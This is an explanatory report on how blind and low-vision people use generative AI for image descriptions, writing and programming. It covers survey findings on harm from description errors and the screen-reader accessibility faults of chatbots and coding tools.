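# How Blind People Use and Understand Generative AI

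## Screen readers, image descriptions and generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, speech or code on request. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people, who have no sight or have sight loss that glasses do not correct, use it for many of the same tasks as everyone else, such as drafting letters or writing programs. They also use it to find out what is on a screen or in front of a camera. For example, a phone app can now describe a photo of a medicine box and answer questions about it. Someone who cannot see the box has a harder time checking the answers, and much of the research on blind people and AI concerns that problem.

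### Reading a screen without seeing it

A screen reader is software that reads the screen aloud or sends it to a braille display, a strip of small pins that rise and fall to form braille characters. Users control it with the keyboard on a computer and with touch gestures on a phone. Apple builds VoiceOver into its devices, Google builds TalkBack into Android, and Windows users can download NVDA for free, according to University of Michigan-Flint's *How Screen Readers Work*. In *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), from the web accessibility organisation WebAIM, 55% of respondents still used JAWS, an older commercial program for Windows, as their main screen reader.

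A screen reader presents a page one item at a time, so its user can't take in the whole layout at once as a sighted person does. The American Foundation for the Blind, in *How Screen Readers Shape User Interactions* (2022), compares this sequence to a film script that the user can skip around in. For each item, the user hears a name and a role, such as "Send, button". The screen reader doesn't mention the button's colour or position, because they don't affect what it does. Few people listen to a long page from top to bottom. Most jump from heading to heading, and 68% of WebAIM's respondents do that first when they want to find something.

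All of this depends on what the page's author put into the code. If a line of large type isn't labeled as a heading, the user cannot jump to it. A traditional screen reader cannot interpret images, so it can only read out the alt text, a written description of the image. If there is no alt text, many screen readers read out the image's file name instead, according to a11ybot's *1.1.1 Non-text Content*, a reference page on web accessibility rules.

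Many images on the web have no useful alt text. WebAIM (2025) ran an automated check on the home pages of the million most popular websites and found no alt text on 18.5% of the images. About 13% of the images that did have alt text had something useless, like the word "image" or a repeat of the text next to it. Of the images with no alt text, 44% were links, so a screen reader user couldn't tell where they led. According to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, the 2026 check found missing or poor alt text on a little over a quarter of images, a slight improvement. But the average page had grown from 58.6 images to 66.6. Alt text also only describes digital images, so it can't help a blind person identify a tin in a kitchen cupboard.

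### Visual help before generative AI

To identify a tin, blind people usually asked somebody. For their 2010 paper *VizWiz*, Bigham, Jayant and colleagues asked 11 blind people how they dealt with visual problems. The participants had tricks for particular situations and turned to a sighted friend when those failed. One described the frustration "when I need sighted help and no one is there". Some blind people emailed photos of themselves to friends or family before a job interview. A program called knfbReader used optical character recognition to convert photographed print into text, but it cost $1,000 and could not reliably handle product labels, handwritten menus or street signs.

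With VizWiz, a system that Bigham and colleagues built, a blind user took a picture with an iPhone and spoke a question about it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, typed answers, and the phone read them aloud. To shorten the wait, the software began recruiting workers as soon as the user started taking the picture. In a trial with 11 blind iPhone users, the first answer took just over two minutes on average. Each question cost about seven cents and received an average of 3.3 answers.

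Getting several answers could also show participants that a photo was too unclear for a reliable answer. One participant asked what temperature the oven was set to. The first worker replied that it looked like 425 degrees but that the image was hard to see, the second said 400 and the third 450. An app that gives one confident answer would not alert the user to this uncertainty.

Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned VizWiz photos and questions into a dataset in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, so that researchers could train and test software on what blind people really ask. The dataset has more than 31,000 photos, each with a spoken question and ten answers from crowdworkers. The photos were often poor, and the questions often couldn't be answered from them. The algorithms of the time did badly both at answering questions and at identifying which ones could be answered.

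Live video removed the need to exchange single photos. Be My Eyes, a company that began in Denmark, launched its app in 2015, according to The National's *Be My Eyes launches digital visual assistant powered by GPT-4* (2023). The app connects a blind caller to a sighted volunteer who looks through the phone's camera. Aira offers the same kind of call with trained professionals. Researchers call this remote sighted assistance. Its great strength is that the helper can respond as things change. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 people, one of whom had set a thermostat with a volunteer's help. The volunteer read out 69, asked what temperature she wanted, and had her turn the dial until it reached 71.

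Calls like this also have drawbacks, including privacy concerns and the need for a helper to be available, but people still use them. In April, Be My Eyes (2026) celebrated reaching a million users and ten million volunteers.

The first generation of AI apps worked without a human helper. Microsoft's *Seeing AI*, a free app that reached Apple's App Store in July 2017, reads text, describes photos and identifies products. TapTapSee does similar work. For years, the descriptions from these apps were mediocre. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, recall an earlier study in which they gave blind and low-vision people an app built on one of Microsoft's captioning models. Only 32% of the 316 descriptions they collected matched what a person would have said about the scene. They also cite work by Granquist and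 colleagues on two reading tools, Seeing AI and OrCam, which identified every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Users of these early apps also couldn't ask follow-up questions. If the caption left out what they wanted to know, they took another photo or called someone.

### Be My AI and the tools of 2026

A vision-language model is a generative model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Some papers call it a "multimodal large language model". On 14 March 2023, Be My Eyes announced an assistant built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's new model (*Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer)*, 2023). By August it had renamed the assistant Be My AI, and nearly 200 testers had tried it in more than 10,000 sessions. The user opens a tab in the app, takes a picture, hears a detailed description and can then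 ask questions about it. Be My Eyes told users they could still call a volunteer to check a result (*Introducing*, 2023).

Image descriptions have become much more accurate. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran a new two-week study with 20 blind and low-vision people, using an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They scored the app's initial descriptions at 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for the captioning model in their earlier study. The comparison was not controlled, since people photographed whatever they needed, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain. Answers to follow-up questions were considerably less reliable than the descriptions. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o.

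In 2026 many products offer the same ability. Google added AI descriptions to TalkBack for images that have no alt text, and later let users ask questions about them (Google, *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*). In May Apple (2026) announced an Image Explorer for VoiceOver that gives more detailed descriptions of photographs, scanned bills and other images. On 1 September Google announced Guided vision, a mode of its Gemini assistant that gives spoken directions for reframing a badly aimed camera. Kay (2026), in *September Android Drop*, listed it as "coming soon", with a footnote warning people not to use it for navigation or for detecting obstacles.

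Smart glasses let blind people use a camera hands-free. Be My Eyes made its volunteers available through Meta's glasses in September 2024, and in March 2026 it added calls to chosen friends and relatives and to the support lines of companies such as Hilton and Tesco (Be My Eyes, 2026). ScribeMe, an app by a blind Egyptian entrepreneur, runs on phones and Meta glasses and has thousands of users in 140 countries, according to *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026). The developer's sister, who is also blind, used it on safari in Kenya to hear what the animals were doing and how far away they were. Be My AI is also still available, and University of Maryland researchers recently examined how well its answers serve blind users, according to *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026), published in October.

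A company can replace the model behind an app without changing the app's name, so findings about "Be My AI" from 2024 may not hold for the current version.

### How a model turns a photo into an answer

Suppose a user photographs a medicine label and asks what the dose is. The app sends the photo and the question to the model, usually on a company's servers. Many systems shrink large photos first, so very small print can be lost. The software then divides the image into a grid of small patches, and a neural network converts each patch into a long list of numbers that represents some of its content, such as part of a letter or a stretch of red cardboard. The software also splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into its own list of numbers.

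The model now has one sequence, part picture and part text. From it the model calculates a probability for every token that could come first in the answer, and the software picks one, usually from among the likeliest. That token joins the end of the sequence and the calculation runs again for the next. The answer grows in this way until the model produces a marker that ends it, and then the phone reads the text aloud. For an answer of three tokens, w₁, w₂ and w₃, the probability of the whole is:

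P(w₁ | photo, question) × P(w₂ | photo, question, w₁) × P(w₃ | photo, question, w₁, w₂)

The upright bar means "given". Every term depends on the photo, but also on regularities the model learned in training about which words tend to follow which. When the photo is unclear, those regularities can determine which word the model chooses. If glare covers the first digit of the dose, the model might give "200" a probability of 50% and "100" a probability of 40%. The sentence "Take one 200 mg tablet" then reads as smoothly as it would if the probability of "200" were 99%. Nothing in the basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the label. Some newer models can enlarge part of a photo and process it again before answering, which helps, and developers can train a model to decline when the evidence is poor, which researchers call abstention, but neither removes the underlying problem.

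A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as if the image or the facts supported it. Some are easy to catch. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, describe a participant in an American Foundation for the Blind survey who asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. Most of the errors that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found in GPT-4o's follow-up answers were harder to catch because they were plausible, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or 100 mg in place of 200 mg.

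Errors in older tools tended to be easier to notice. When optical character recognition went wrong, it often produced gaps or jumbled letters that a listener could hear. A vision-language model writes fluent prose even when its facts are wrong, and people may trust it because it is detailed and sounds human.

A sighted person who gets a wrong answer about a photo can usually check it by looking at the photo. A blind person cannot, and other checks, such as touch or asking someone else, take time and do not always work. Someone with low vision may be able to see part of the picture but not the part that matters. This problem is specific to visual material; if a chatbot gets a historical date wrong, a blind person with a screen reader can look it up much as anyone else would. In 2025 the American Foundation for the Blind published the predictions of 32 experts on AI and disability, who expected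 AI picture descriptions to contain mistakes that users would not notice. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest the same difficulty as one possible reason why blind and low-vision (BLV) users reported harmful errors more than twice as often as sighted users did. They also point out that BLV users more often rely on descriptions for financial and medical documents, where mistakes are more serious.

### Who takes part in the studies

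Blind and low-vision people differ in how much they can see and when they lost their sight. Of Xie and colleagues' 14 interviewees, ten were totally blind and four had some sight. Ten had had their condition from birth, one developed it at 14, and another had low vision from infancy and lost the rest of her sight in 2021. Someone who remembers colours and faces may want a different description from someone who has never seen them, and someone with partial sight may need help only with the small print.

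Screen reader users differ in skill as well as sight. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 72% of people who rated themselves advanced screen reader users went to the headings first on a long page, compared with 41% of beginners. The beginner figure is based on only about 60 people, or 3.4% of respondents, while 58% of respondents called themselves advanced. WebAIM did not control its sample and warns that it may not represent all screen reader users.

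The studies of AI also lean toward experienced users. Xie and colleagues recruited interviewees through their existing contacts and those people's acquaintances, and accepted only people who had used Be My AI for at least two months. All 20 participants in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues were expert users of visual description apps, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, and some contributed far more entries than others (from 5 to 62). Neither study includes people who tried such an app without success and gave up, or beginners like Charlie Haley, an 87-year-old in Pittsburgh. Haley was only starting to learn to use AI smart glasses when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh veterans with visual impairments offered a measure of independence* (2026) appeared in November, and his pressing question was about being able to read.

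This could skew the results either way. Experienced users have probably learned when to distrust an answer, so beginners could do worse with the same app. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks and so run into more errors. The direction is clearer for figures on how many people use these tools. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed disabled adults who already used AI at least occasionally, and 79% of its BLV participants used AI descriptions. The share among blind people in general is probably lower.

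## What blind people use generative AI for, and what they gain and lose

The fullest figures on how blind people use AI descriptions come from a 2025 survey of US adults by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB). *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results in March, and Hanuschock and Silverman published a closer analysis of descriptions and captions in August. The survey is strongest on how often people use these tools and how many have been harmed by an error. Most of the evidence on what people gain comes from interview studies of a few dozen people each.

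### The American Foundation for the Blind survey

Between 1 July and 15 October 2025, 1,735 adult AI users completed the survey. Of these, 1,070 reported a disability or health condition and 665 didn't. They could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. AFB defined AI as "technology that can think, learn, and make decisions on its own", a definition broad enough to include Siri, automatic captions and self-driving cars.

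To find users of visual descriptions, AFB asked whether people had used AI to turn pictures into text, for example to describe a photo or read print aloud. It left out 83 people who skipped the later questions or whose answers showed that they didn't really use descriptions, leaving 622. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision. The other 332 were sighted, and about half of them had some other disability.

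| | BLV users (290) | Sighted users (332) |
|---|---|---|
| Read text | 93% | 60% |
| Describe photos | 78% | 42% |
| Describe scenes | 78% | 44% |
| Describe videos | 39% | 40% |
| Use descriptions at least once a day | 51% | 9% |
| Report that an error hurt them | 21% | 9% |

Among blind and low-vision users, 76% also used descriptions to learn details about an object, such as what is in a can. Thirty-six percent used descriptions weekly, and 15% used them less often. The figure for reading text probably includes some people whose app used ordinary optical character recognition, because the American Foundation for the Blind's question covered any AI that reads print aloud.

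Of the 622 users, 8% called the descriptions extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate and 29% somewhat accurate. Disabled users, most of whom were blind or had low vision, rated the descriptions higher than nondisabled users did, with 59% choosing "mostly accurate" compared with 52%.

This doesn't mean the descriptions were better for disabled people. The pattern was reversed for automatic captions, which disabled users rated lower than nondisabled users did. Silverman and colleagues take this to mean that disabled people can spot caption errors more easily than description errors. Another possibility is that blind people compare a description with having none, while sighted people compare it with the picture. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence of the descriptions' accuracy.

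### Why blind users report more harm

AFB also asked whether a mistake in a description had ever hurt people or made their lives harder. Among BLV users, 61 (21%) said yes, compared with 29 sighted users (9%). The rate among sighted users was about the same whether or not they had another disability, so disability in general doesn't explain the gap. The gap is also too wide to be chance in groups of this size.

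Some errors could have been serious. One participant used AI to read and fill in tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and it gave information that "would have caused serious tax filing mistakes" if nobody had checked it. The person AI told to chew tablets from a tube of skin medicine noticed the mistake at once, but now always confirms such labels with a human. Both caught the error in time, so the harm was mostly alarm and extra work.

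A third participant, who was BLV, may have lost more. A job application included a test that required decisions based on pictures. The participant used ChatGPT through Siri to find out what the pictures showed, but the descriptions kept changing, and the participant didn't get the job. (An employer who sets a test in pictures deserves at least as much of the blame.)

One of Hanuschock and Silverman's explanations was that BLV users can't check a description by eye. The caption results offer some support, because deaf and hard-of-hearing people can't check captions by ear, and 24% of them reported harm from caption errors, compared with 4% of nondisabled users. But 57 of the 473 hearing people with other disabilities also reported harm, which is 12% (the report prints 15%), or about three times the nondisabled rate. Since these people could hear the original speech, being unable to check doesn't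 fully explain the harm from captions, and it may not fully explain the harm from descriptions.

Their other explanation was that BLV users rely on descriptions for riskier tasks. AFB didn't ask how much was at stake each time someone used a description, so the only evidence is a handful of quotations. Interviews with 19 experienced BLV users in *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) are partial evidence against it. These users were happy to have AI draft an email but preferred a person for financial, medical and navigation questions. People don't always follow such rules, though, and as Dey and colleagues point out, a user can't always tell in advance that a question will matter.

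A simpler explanation, which AFB doesn't test, is that BLV people use descriptions far more often and so meet more errors. If "daily" means 365 descriptions a year, "weekly" means 52 and "less than once a week" means 12, the average BLV user would get about 207 descriptions a year and the average sighted user about 55. (The published shares for sighted users add up to 110%, but correcting for that changes the result very little.) BLV users would then get nearly four times as many descriptions, while the share reporting harm was only 2.4 times as high. Under these assumptions, a single description is no more likely to harm a BLV user than a sighted one.

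This rough estimate could easily understate the harm the apps do. AFB counted people rather than errors, so someone harmed by descriptions five times counts once. BLV users probably also miss some errors because nothing alerts them. Both problems would hide harm among BLV users in particular. Comparing daily and weekly BLV users would help separate the effect of frequency from the other explanations, but Hanuschock and Silverman don't give that comparison. Whatever the risk of each description, someone who depends on them every day runs a greater risk over a year than someone who uses them less often.

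These figures come from people who chose to take part. Of all participants, 84% had a job and about 72% had at least a bachelor's degree. AFB doesn't give those shares for BLV participants separately, but a group like this can't show how an older, unemployed beginner gets on with AI. The survey also can't provide an error rate, which would require comparing descriptions with the original pictures. Participants reported on whatever apps they had used and may have been recalling mistakes from years earlier, so the 21% doesn't apply to any particular model. The count also depends on who qualifies as a user. Silverman and colleagues reported 106 people with harmful errors in March, and the August analysis reported 90 after the exclusions.

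### Richer descriptions of photos and places

In early 2024, Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind people who used chatbots and Be My AI (*I look at it as the king of knowledge*, 2024). Almost all liked that Be My AI gave much more detail than the "one or two sentence" descriptions they got from sighted people. It typically described the foreground and then the background, including clothes, objects, colours and the general mood. Gina (a pseudonym), an instructor for the blind, had come to prefer it because "some people just don't know how to describe things to blind people".

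A more detailed description isn't necessarily more accurate. When Adnin and Das tried Be My AI on a stock photo of a man walking a dog, it said his white cane was in his left hand and the lead in his right, but it was the other way round. It also told a participant that her raincoat had hearts and stars on it, when the pattern was clouds and raindrops. A mistake about a raincoat does little harm, but a listener has no reason to doubt details like these.

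Truthdig's *How the Blind Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, an essay written by a blind writer when Be My AI ran on GPT-4, describes everyday uses. The writer read tax documents, found an album misshelved months before, and located an empty stool in a bar without feeling around for one. The essay also quotes M. Leona Godin, a blind author and scholar, who used the app every day for things like cooking instructions and the ingredients of a face cleanser. She also used it for research in the New York Public Library's photography collection. It made mistakes, but it told her enough to decide which photographs were worth asking a sighted person about.

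Godin's method works because a mistake at the first stage does little harm. She might pass over a photograph she would have wanted, but she won't publish a false claim about one as long as a person checks the ones she uses. Someone using AI to read a medicine label has no second check unless they arrange one. Before using Be My AI, the Truthdig writer had to agree not to use it to navigate or to tell prescription bottles apart.

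Interviewees also valued asking other people for less help. Participants in Dey and colleagues' study asked family and friends for routine help less often and saved their requests for things that needed a person. Some preferred an app for personal matters that they didn't want to share with anyone they knew, although most users in the AFB survey would rather have a person read sensitive papers if the app passes the images to a company. People who ask an app instead of a relative lose some safeguards against errors, because a relative who misreads a label may sound unsure, can look again and has to answer for the mistake.

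### Writing and learning

Blind people use chatbots to write for much the same reasons as sighted people. In the AFB survey, 58% of disabled participants and 64% of nondisabled participants used AI for writing or taking notes. Among those who did, BLV people were somewhat more likely than sighted people to call it extremely helpful (55% compared with 47%). Ten percent of BLV people called it "a little helpful", half the sighted share. Adnin and Das suggest this is because writing software is often hard to use with a screen reader, so blind writers are more likely to leave spelling and formatting mistakes. A chatbot can fix these all at once.

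Their interviewees used generative AI for much more than proofreading. They had it turn rough notes into cover letters, course outlines and recommendation letters. Two participants copied Be My AI's descriptions of their pictures into ChatGPT and asked it to write social media posts or stories from them. Another used it to organize her symptoms before seeing a doctor, and a mother used it to get ideas for birthday party games that her blind daughter and the other guests could play by touch.

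The time saved varied. Many participants found ChatGPT's prose robotic or overblown and rewrote it. Ethan, who managed assistive technology, stopped using it for emails because the editing was "actually more work". When he asked ChatGPT to update an old résumé, it replaced his name with "Chris". A blind person can catch a mistake like that by reading the draft with a screen reader, so AI is safer to use for text than for photos. The model was probably GPT-3.5, the version he reported using, and current models write much better.

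Several people also described chatbots as patient teachers. Julia, a community manager, told Adnin and Das that she didn't "feel silly asking stupid questions". A disabled student in the AFB survey, who had trouble focusing, valued "a partner/tutor who doesn't get impatient with me". That student may well have been sighted, and patient teachers appeal to sighted people too, but a blind learner may have fewer places to go for help. Henry, a totally blind musician, had found the documentation for programming languages overwhelming and had never met anyone with the time to teach him. He said he had learned more from ChatGPT in a year than in the previous twenty. When it named the functions he needed for a Windows app, he looked them up in the official documentation to check the code it had given him.

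### Programming and building tools

Professional programmers report some of the largest gains. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025, when the tools included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One had sometimes spent a whole day searching a thousand lines of code character by character for an error. He pasted such a file into ChatGPT, which found a missing parenthesis on line 998. He fixed it and the program worked.

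Another used ChatGPT to make sense of the output of a Linux command that lists running programs in a table. His screen reader didn't indicate which column a number belonged to, so he used to memorise the order of the columns and count along each row. A third used AI in meetings where colleagues reviewed the design of a screen. He previously had to ask them to describe everything on it, and he couldn't ask about anything they left out. With AI, he could check for missing items himself.

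Besides saving time, AI helped people in their careers. One programmer said he had lost many projects because he told clients he was blind, and AI made it easier not to mention it. For another programmer, in Brazil, an AI subscription was a far cheaper aid than a braille display, which would have cost about $4,000.

The main drawback was having to check the AI's output. Sighted programmers can skim suggested code, but screen reader users have to listen to it, which sometimes took longer than writing the code themselves. Some participants couldn't check descriptions of complicated pictures such as flow charts without asking a sighted colleague, even though not having to bother colleagues was one of their main reasons for using AI. One participant said blind programmers "stand to benefit the most" but are also the least able to tell when the model is wrong. Coding models have become far more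 capable since these interviews, which should reduce errors, but listening to code still takes just as long.

Blind people can now have AI build the tools they want. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026), five blind and low-vision people used an app that let them describe a camera tool in ordinary language and have a coding agent write it. Over two months they made 37 tools. All five wanted one that could find their Uber, and two tried to build it. Others made a mail sorter, a makeup checker and a tool that checks the moves in a chess game. One made a light detector that gives its readings in words, which a deafblind person can read on a braille display, because the version in Seeing AI only plays tones.

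Many of the tools didn't work well. One participant dictated his early requests in a stream of thoughts, and none of his first five tools succeeded. He did better with the Uber finder, for which he typed out exactly what he wanted. All five participants were highly skilled, including two PhD students and a software engineer, so the study is better evidence of what tools blind people want than of what most of them could build today. During the study, the participants moved from practical needs, such as finding ingredients in the kitchen, to things they were curious about, such as the hand gestures sighted people make while talking.

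### Blind artists and image generators

An image generator lets people make pictures from written requests without drawing, but a blind user may be unable to judge the result. In *GenAssist*, Huh, Peng and Pavel (2023) asked eight blind or low-vision people who regularly made or used images to try the image generator Midjourney. Six were totally blind, and none had used such a tool before. Participants wrote one request for a news article's cover picture and another for any image they liked, and the researchers sent back four candidates for each. Huh and colleagues then built a system that describes the candidates in detail and helps users check whether each one matches the request.

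In *Exploring Use and Perceptions of Generative AI Art Tools by Blind Artists*, Raman and Brady (2024) interviewed six working artists. One, a potter, was totally blind, and the other five were legally blind, meaning they had severe sight loss but generally some remaining vision. Each artist gave a sighted researcher requests to enter into Midjourney, and the researcher described the resulting images when asked. The potter therefore judged the images entirely from the researcher's descriptions.

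The potter asked for an image of a mask he had already made, in the shape of a hand with a ring on each finger and braille letters on the rings spelling "dream". The images didn't resemble his mask and the braille was wrong. Another artist asked for a mouse reading a braille book inside a lightbulb. Only one of the images showed an animal that might be touching the page, and in another the mouse was reading by eye. She also asked for a guide dog and its handler walking through the stars, and the dog wore an ordinary lead instead of a guide dog's equipment. A sighted customer might not notice these errors, and a blind artist working alone would need a description that mentioned them to know they were there.

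Most of the artists were still interested. One got ideas for new paintings from the images. A graphic designer who was losing her sight thought AI might do her Photoshop touch-ups if they became too difficult for her. The potter was relaxed about competition from AI because he saw the idea as the creative part and the machine's contribution as technical. The two who worked only in digital art were more worried. People had repeatedly assumed that one of them used AI, even though she posted time-lapse videos of herself drawing. The other felt that comparisons with AI devalued her work, when she already had to prove that she was blind "enough".

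The study had only six artists and one session with each, so it doesn't show how many blind artists would take up these tools, and Midjourney's images have improved since. Better images would not as easily answer the artists' questions about how the tool learned. The artist who had asked for the guide dog wanted to know how she could send in pictures of labyrinths, which she makes, and of real guide dog equipment, so that the system would get them right.

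## Using chat programs and other software with a screen reader

To use a chatbot, a screen reader user has to find the message box, send a request and find the reply. These steps are harder on a chat page than on an ordinary web page because a chat page keeps changing. New text appears a few words at a time, away from where the user is typing. Sighted users can see it arrive, but a screen reader stays where its user left it and doesn't announce new text unless the page's code tells it to.

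### What a chat page has to provide

Every button needs a name in the code. A sighted user will probably guess that an icon of two overlapping sheets copies text, but a screen reader that finds no name just announces "button". Each message needs a heading so that users can jump between messages with one key, as they do between sections of an article. The page also needs landmarks, which are regions that the code marks as navigation, main content and so on. With landmarks, a user can skip a list of fifty old chats and go straight to the current one. Keyboard shortcuts to the message box and the latest answer save more time.

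Announcing the answer is the hardest part to get right. Developers use a live region, a part of the page whose changes a screen reader reads aloud even when the user is elsewhere on the page. The screen reader can keep interrupting itself with half-finished sentences if the code sends every fragment of the answer there, but if the code sends nothing, the user has to check for the answer manually.

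*Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people learn about charts, used a chat page that works well with a screen reader. The researchers tested and revised it with a blind co-author. The page announces "AI is thinking" and reads out the answer when it arrives. The user's messages are level-five headings and the assistant's are level-six, because web pages rarely use those levels for anything else. Before each message, the screen reader also reads "You said" or "Assistant said", labels that are hidden from sighted visitors.

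### Faults and workarounds in early 2024

The big chatbots had very little of this when Adnin and Das held their interviews between January and March 2024. Participants shared their screens and their screen readers' speech, so the researchers could hear the faults for themselves. In every session, ChatGPT's buttons for copying an answer, regenerating it and marking it as bad had no names. People worked out what the buttons did by trial and error or left them alone. (An unlabeled feedback button also affects what users believe about how the tool learns.)

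ChatGPT and Claude had no proper headings or landmarks, and no shortcut for moving between messages. Kevin, a small business owner, had to "brute force" his way through the whole conversation with the arrow keys. Copilot and Bard (later renamed Gemini) put sample prompts and advertisements in front of the message box. Participants also got no notice when an answer was ready, and one said she had to "dig for it".

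Participants found clever workarounds, but these were unreliable. ChatGPT displayed a small picture beside each of the user's messages and its own icon beside each reply, and screen readers announced both as "graphic". Some participants therefore used the shortcut for the next graphic to move through the conversation. The icons weren't meant for navigation, and a redesign without them would have broken this method. Three people switched to their phones, where the small screen made things easier to find by touch, although the page sometimes scrolled unexpectedly. Kevin copied answers into a notepad and read them there. Even Be My AI, an app made for blind people, lost the conversation about a photo when the user left it.

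Cha and colleagues heard similar complaints from software professionals in mid-2024 and early 2025. Gemini had a heading for each answer by then, but ChatGPT users still had to listen to their own prompt again before they reached the reply. Updates made matters worse because buttons gained names and then lost them, so people had to learn the page again. Vangala (2024) described one such fault that December in *ChatGPT*, a post on AppleVis, a forum for blind technology users. When ChatGPT's website opened, the keyboard cursor got stuck in a dialog box where the screen reader announced only "blank".

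### What the companies had fixed by late 2026

ChatGPT has improved in some ways. According to SUNY Empire's undated guide *How to Use ChatGPT with JAWS Screen Reader*, JAWS announces the message box by name, and users may be able to jump between messages by heading. Illinois State University tells iPhone users that the app can vibrate while ChatGPT is responding, so they can tell without seeing the screen.

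Newer features have brought new faults. In July 2026 a paying subscriber, Darren12 (2026), reported on AppleVis that NVDA could no longer reliably operate ChatGPT's "Add files and more" menu. NVDA read out options such as Deep Research, but pressing Enter often turned on the microphone instead. Other users confirmed the problem and worked around it by having NVDA simulate a mouse click. That didn't help in the new Windows app, where NVDA couldn't detect the menu. iAccessibility's *Accessibility Review of OpenAI’s New Atlas Browser on Mac* found that, when the browser was new, its text field didn't work properly with the screen reader, so the reviewer couldn't write a message.

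In March 2026, Claude's website still had the main fault of 2024. The developer wiscer tested it with NVDA for *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai* (2026) and got no announcement when an answer was finished. The dialog that lists the keyboard shortcuts was also unreadable with a screen reader. wiscer makes a free browser extension that addresses these faults, and so had a reason to look for them, but the experience of Anouk Radix, a blind user, supports the general complaint. She commented under the analysis that the site was usable for her every day because of her own script, which adds headings to the messages and announces each answer once, when it is complete.

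wiscer found that Claude's answers weren't in a live region, but Radix had to turn live regions off because they made the screen reader repeat partial text. The accounts may differ because the site changed between them or because they describe different parts of it.

Switching to a phone, a workaround in 2024, doesn't reliably avoid screen-reader problems either. ONCE, the Spanish organisation of blind people, tested Claude's iPhone app on 24 July 2026 (ONCE's *Ficha aplicaciones móviles*). In conversations with several messages, VoiceOver's position jumped unexpectedly, skipping some of the text. This is worse than a missing label because the listener may not know that anything is missing. Readers who used only a braille display had even more difficulty because they couldn't explore the screen by touch to find the skipped text. ONCE rated the app generally good for people with low vision.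 It supports dark mode and larger text, though a few titles stay small.

Google has been more open about its accessibility faults than its main rivals. In its *Gemini Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025), Google grades the Gemini website against the international web accessibility guidelines, WCAG. Of the 31 criteria at the most basic level, it graded 15 as fully met, 14 as partly met and two as not applicable. On about two thirds of the pages tested, including the page for a new chat, a screen reader might not alert its user to new content. Google tested only with NVDA in Chrome on Windows, so the report does not cover phones. According to *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026), OpenAI has no comparable public report for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's covers only Claude's Enterprise app for iOS.

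Microsoft publishes instructions for using Copilot with a screen reader. The cursor starts in the message box, and users can listen for named buttons such as "Start a new chat". The instructions suggest that Microsoft has considered screen reader users, but they are weaker evidence of how well Copilot works with a screen reader than a test by a blind user would be.

Each of these tests covers one product on one date, often with one screen reader. But they show that a fault can return after a company has fixed it, and that companies can release new menus without working keyboard controls. So a chatbot that passes an employer's check before purchase could be unusable for a blind employee six months later.

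### Why blind programmers use AI at work, and why some avoid it

All 39 software professionals whom Cha and colleagues interviewed had used generative AI, and about five in eight used it daily. Finding bugs faster was only one of their reasons. Programming manuals often come as PDFs without the structure that a screen reader needs, and AI can make them readable. It can also turn colleagues' screenshots of code back into text. One participant, who called AI "the colleague that doesn't get annoyed at me", said that each request to a human colleague takes up two people's paid hours and that repeated requests become harder to make.

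Some reasons for avoiding AI are specific to blind people. One participant used AI to read log files, which are long records of what programs do. He worried that passing on an AI error would make him "look stupid" because sighted colleagues would read the logs themselves. Others limited AI to low-stakes work such as brainstorming and routine code.

Employers' rules were another obstacle. Eight participants worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five said they used it anyway, some on personal laptops. A ban slows a sighted programmer down, but it can leave a blind programmer unable to keep up with written messages while listening to the speaker in a meeting. Cha and colleagues recommend that employers treat AI as a possible accommodation for disability. That seems right when the tool keeps company data safe, but it doesn't help if the approved tool is inaccessible. One participant's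 company had built its own version of ChatGPT, and he couldn't tell what it did because it didn't work with his screen reader.

### Which coding tools work with a screen reader

GitHub Copilot suggests code as the programmer types. A sighted programmer sees the suggestion in grey and can ignore it by typing on. In Cha and colleagues' interviews, a participant complained that Copilot's default settings beeped at every suggestion and then interrupted his screen reader to read it out. Even when Copilot only plays a sound, the programmer may have to open a separate list, listen to the suggested code line by line, and then accept or reject it, according to earlier research described in *LipCoder* (2026). Some of Cha and colleagues' participants switched features off or asked their questions on Copilot's website instead, where they got an answer only when they wanted one.

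Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor can read chat answers aloud automatically and show them as plain text in an "accessible view", according to *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025). Opinions of Copilot in the interviews ranged from "very good" to "awful", which may depend partly on whether people had found the right settings.

Cursor, a code editor designed around AI, fared worse. One participant had watched sighted developers produce far more code with it than with Copilot, but he said accessibility was "not there" and wondered what he was missing. Cursor's accessibility may have improved since those interviews ended in February 2025.

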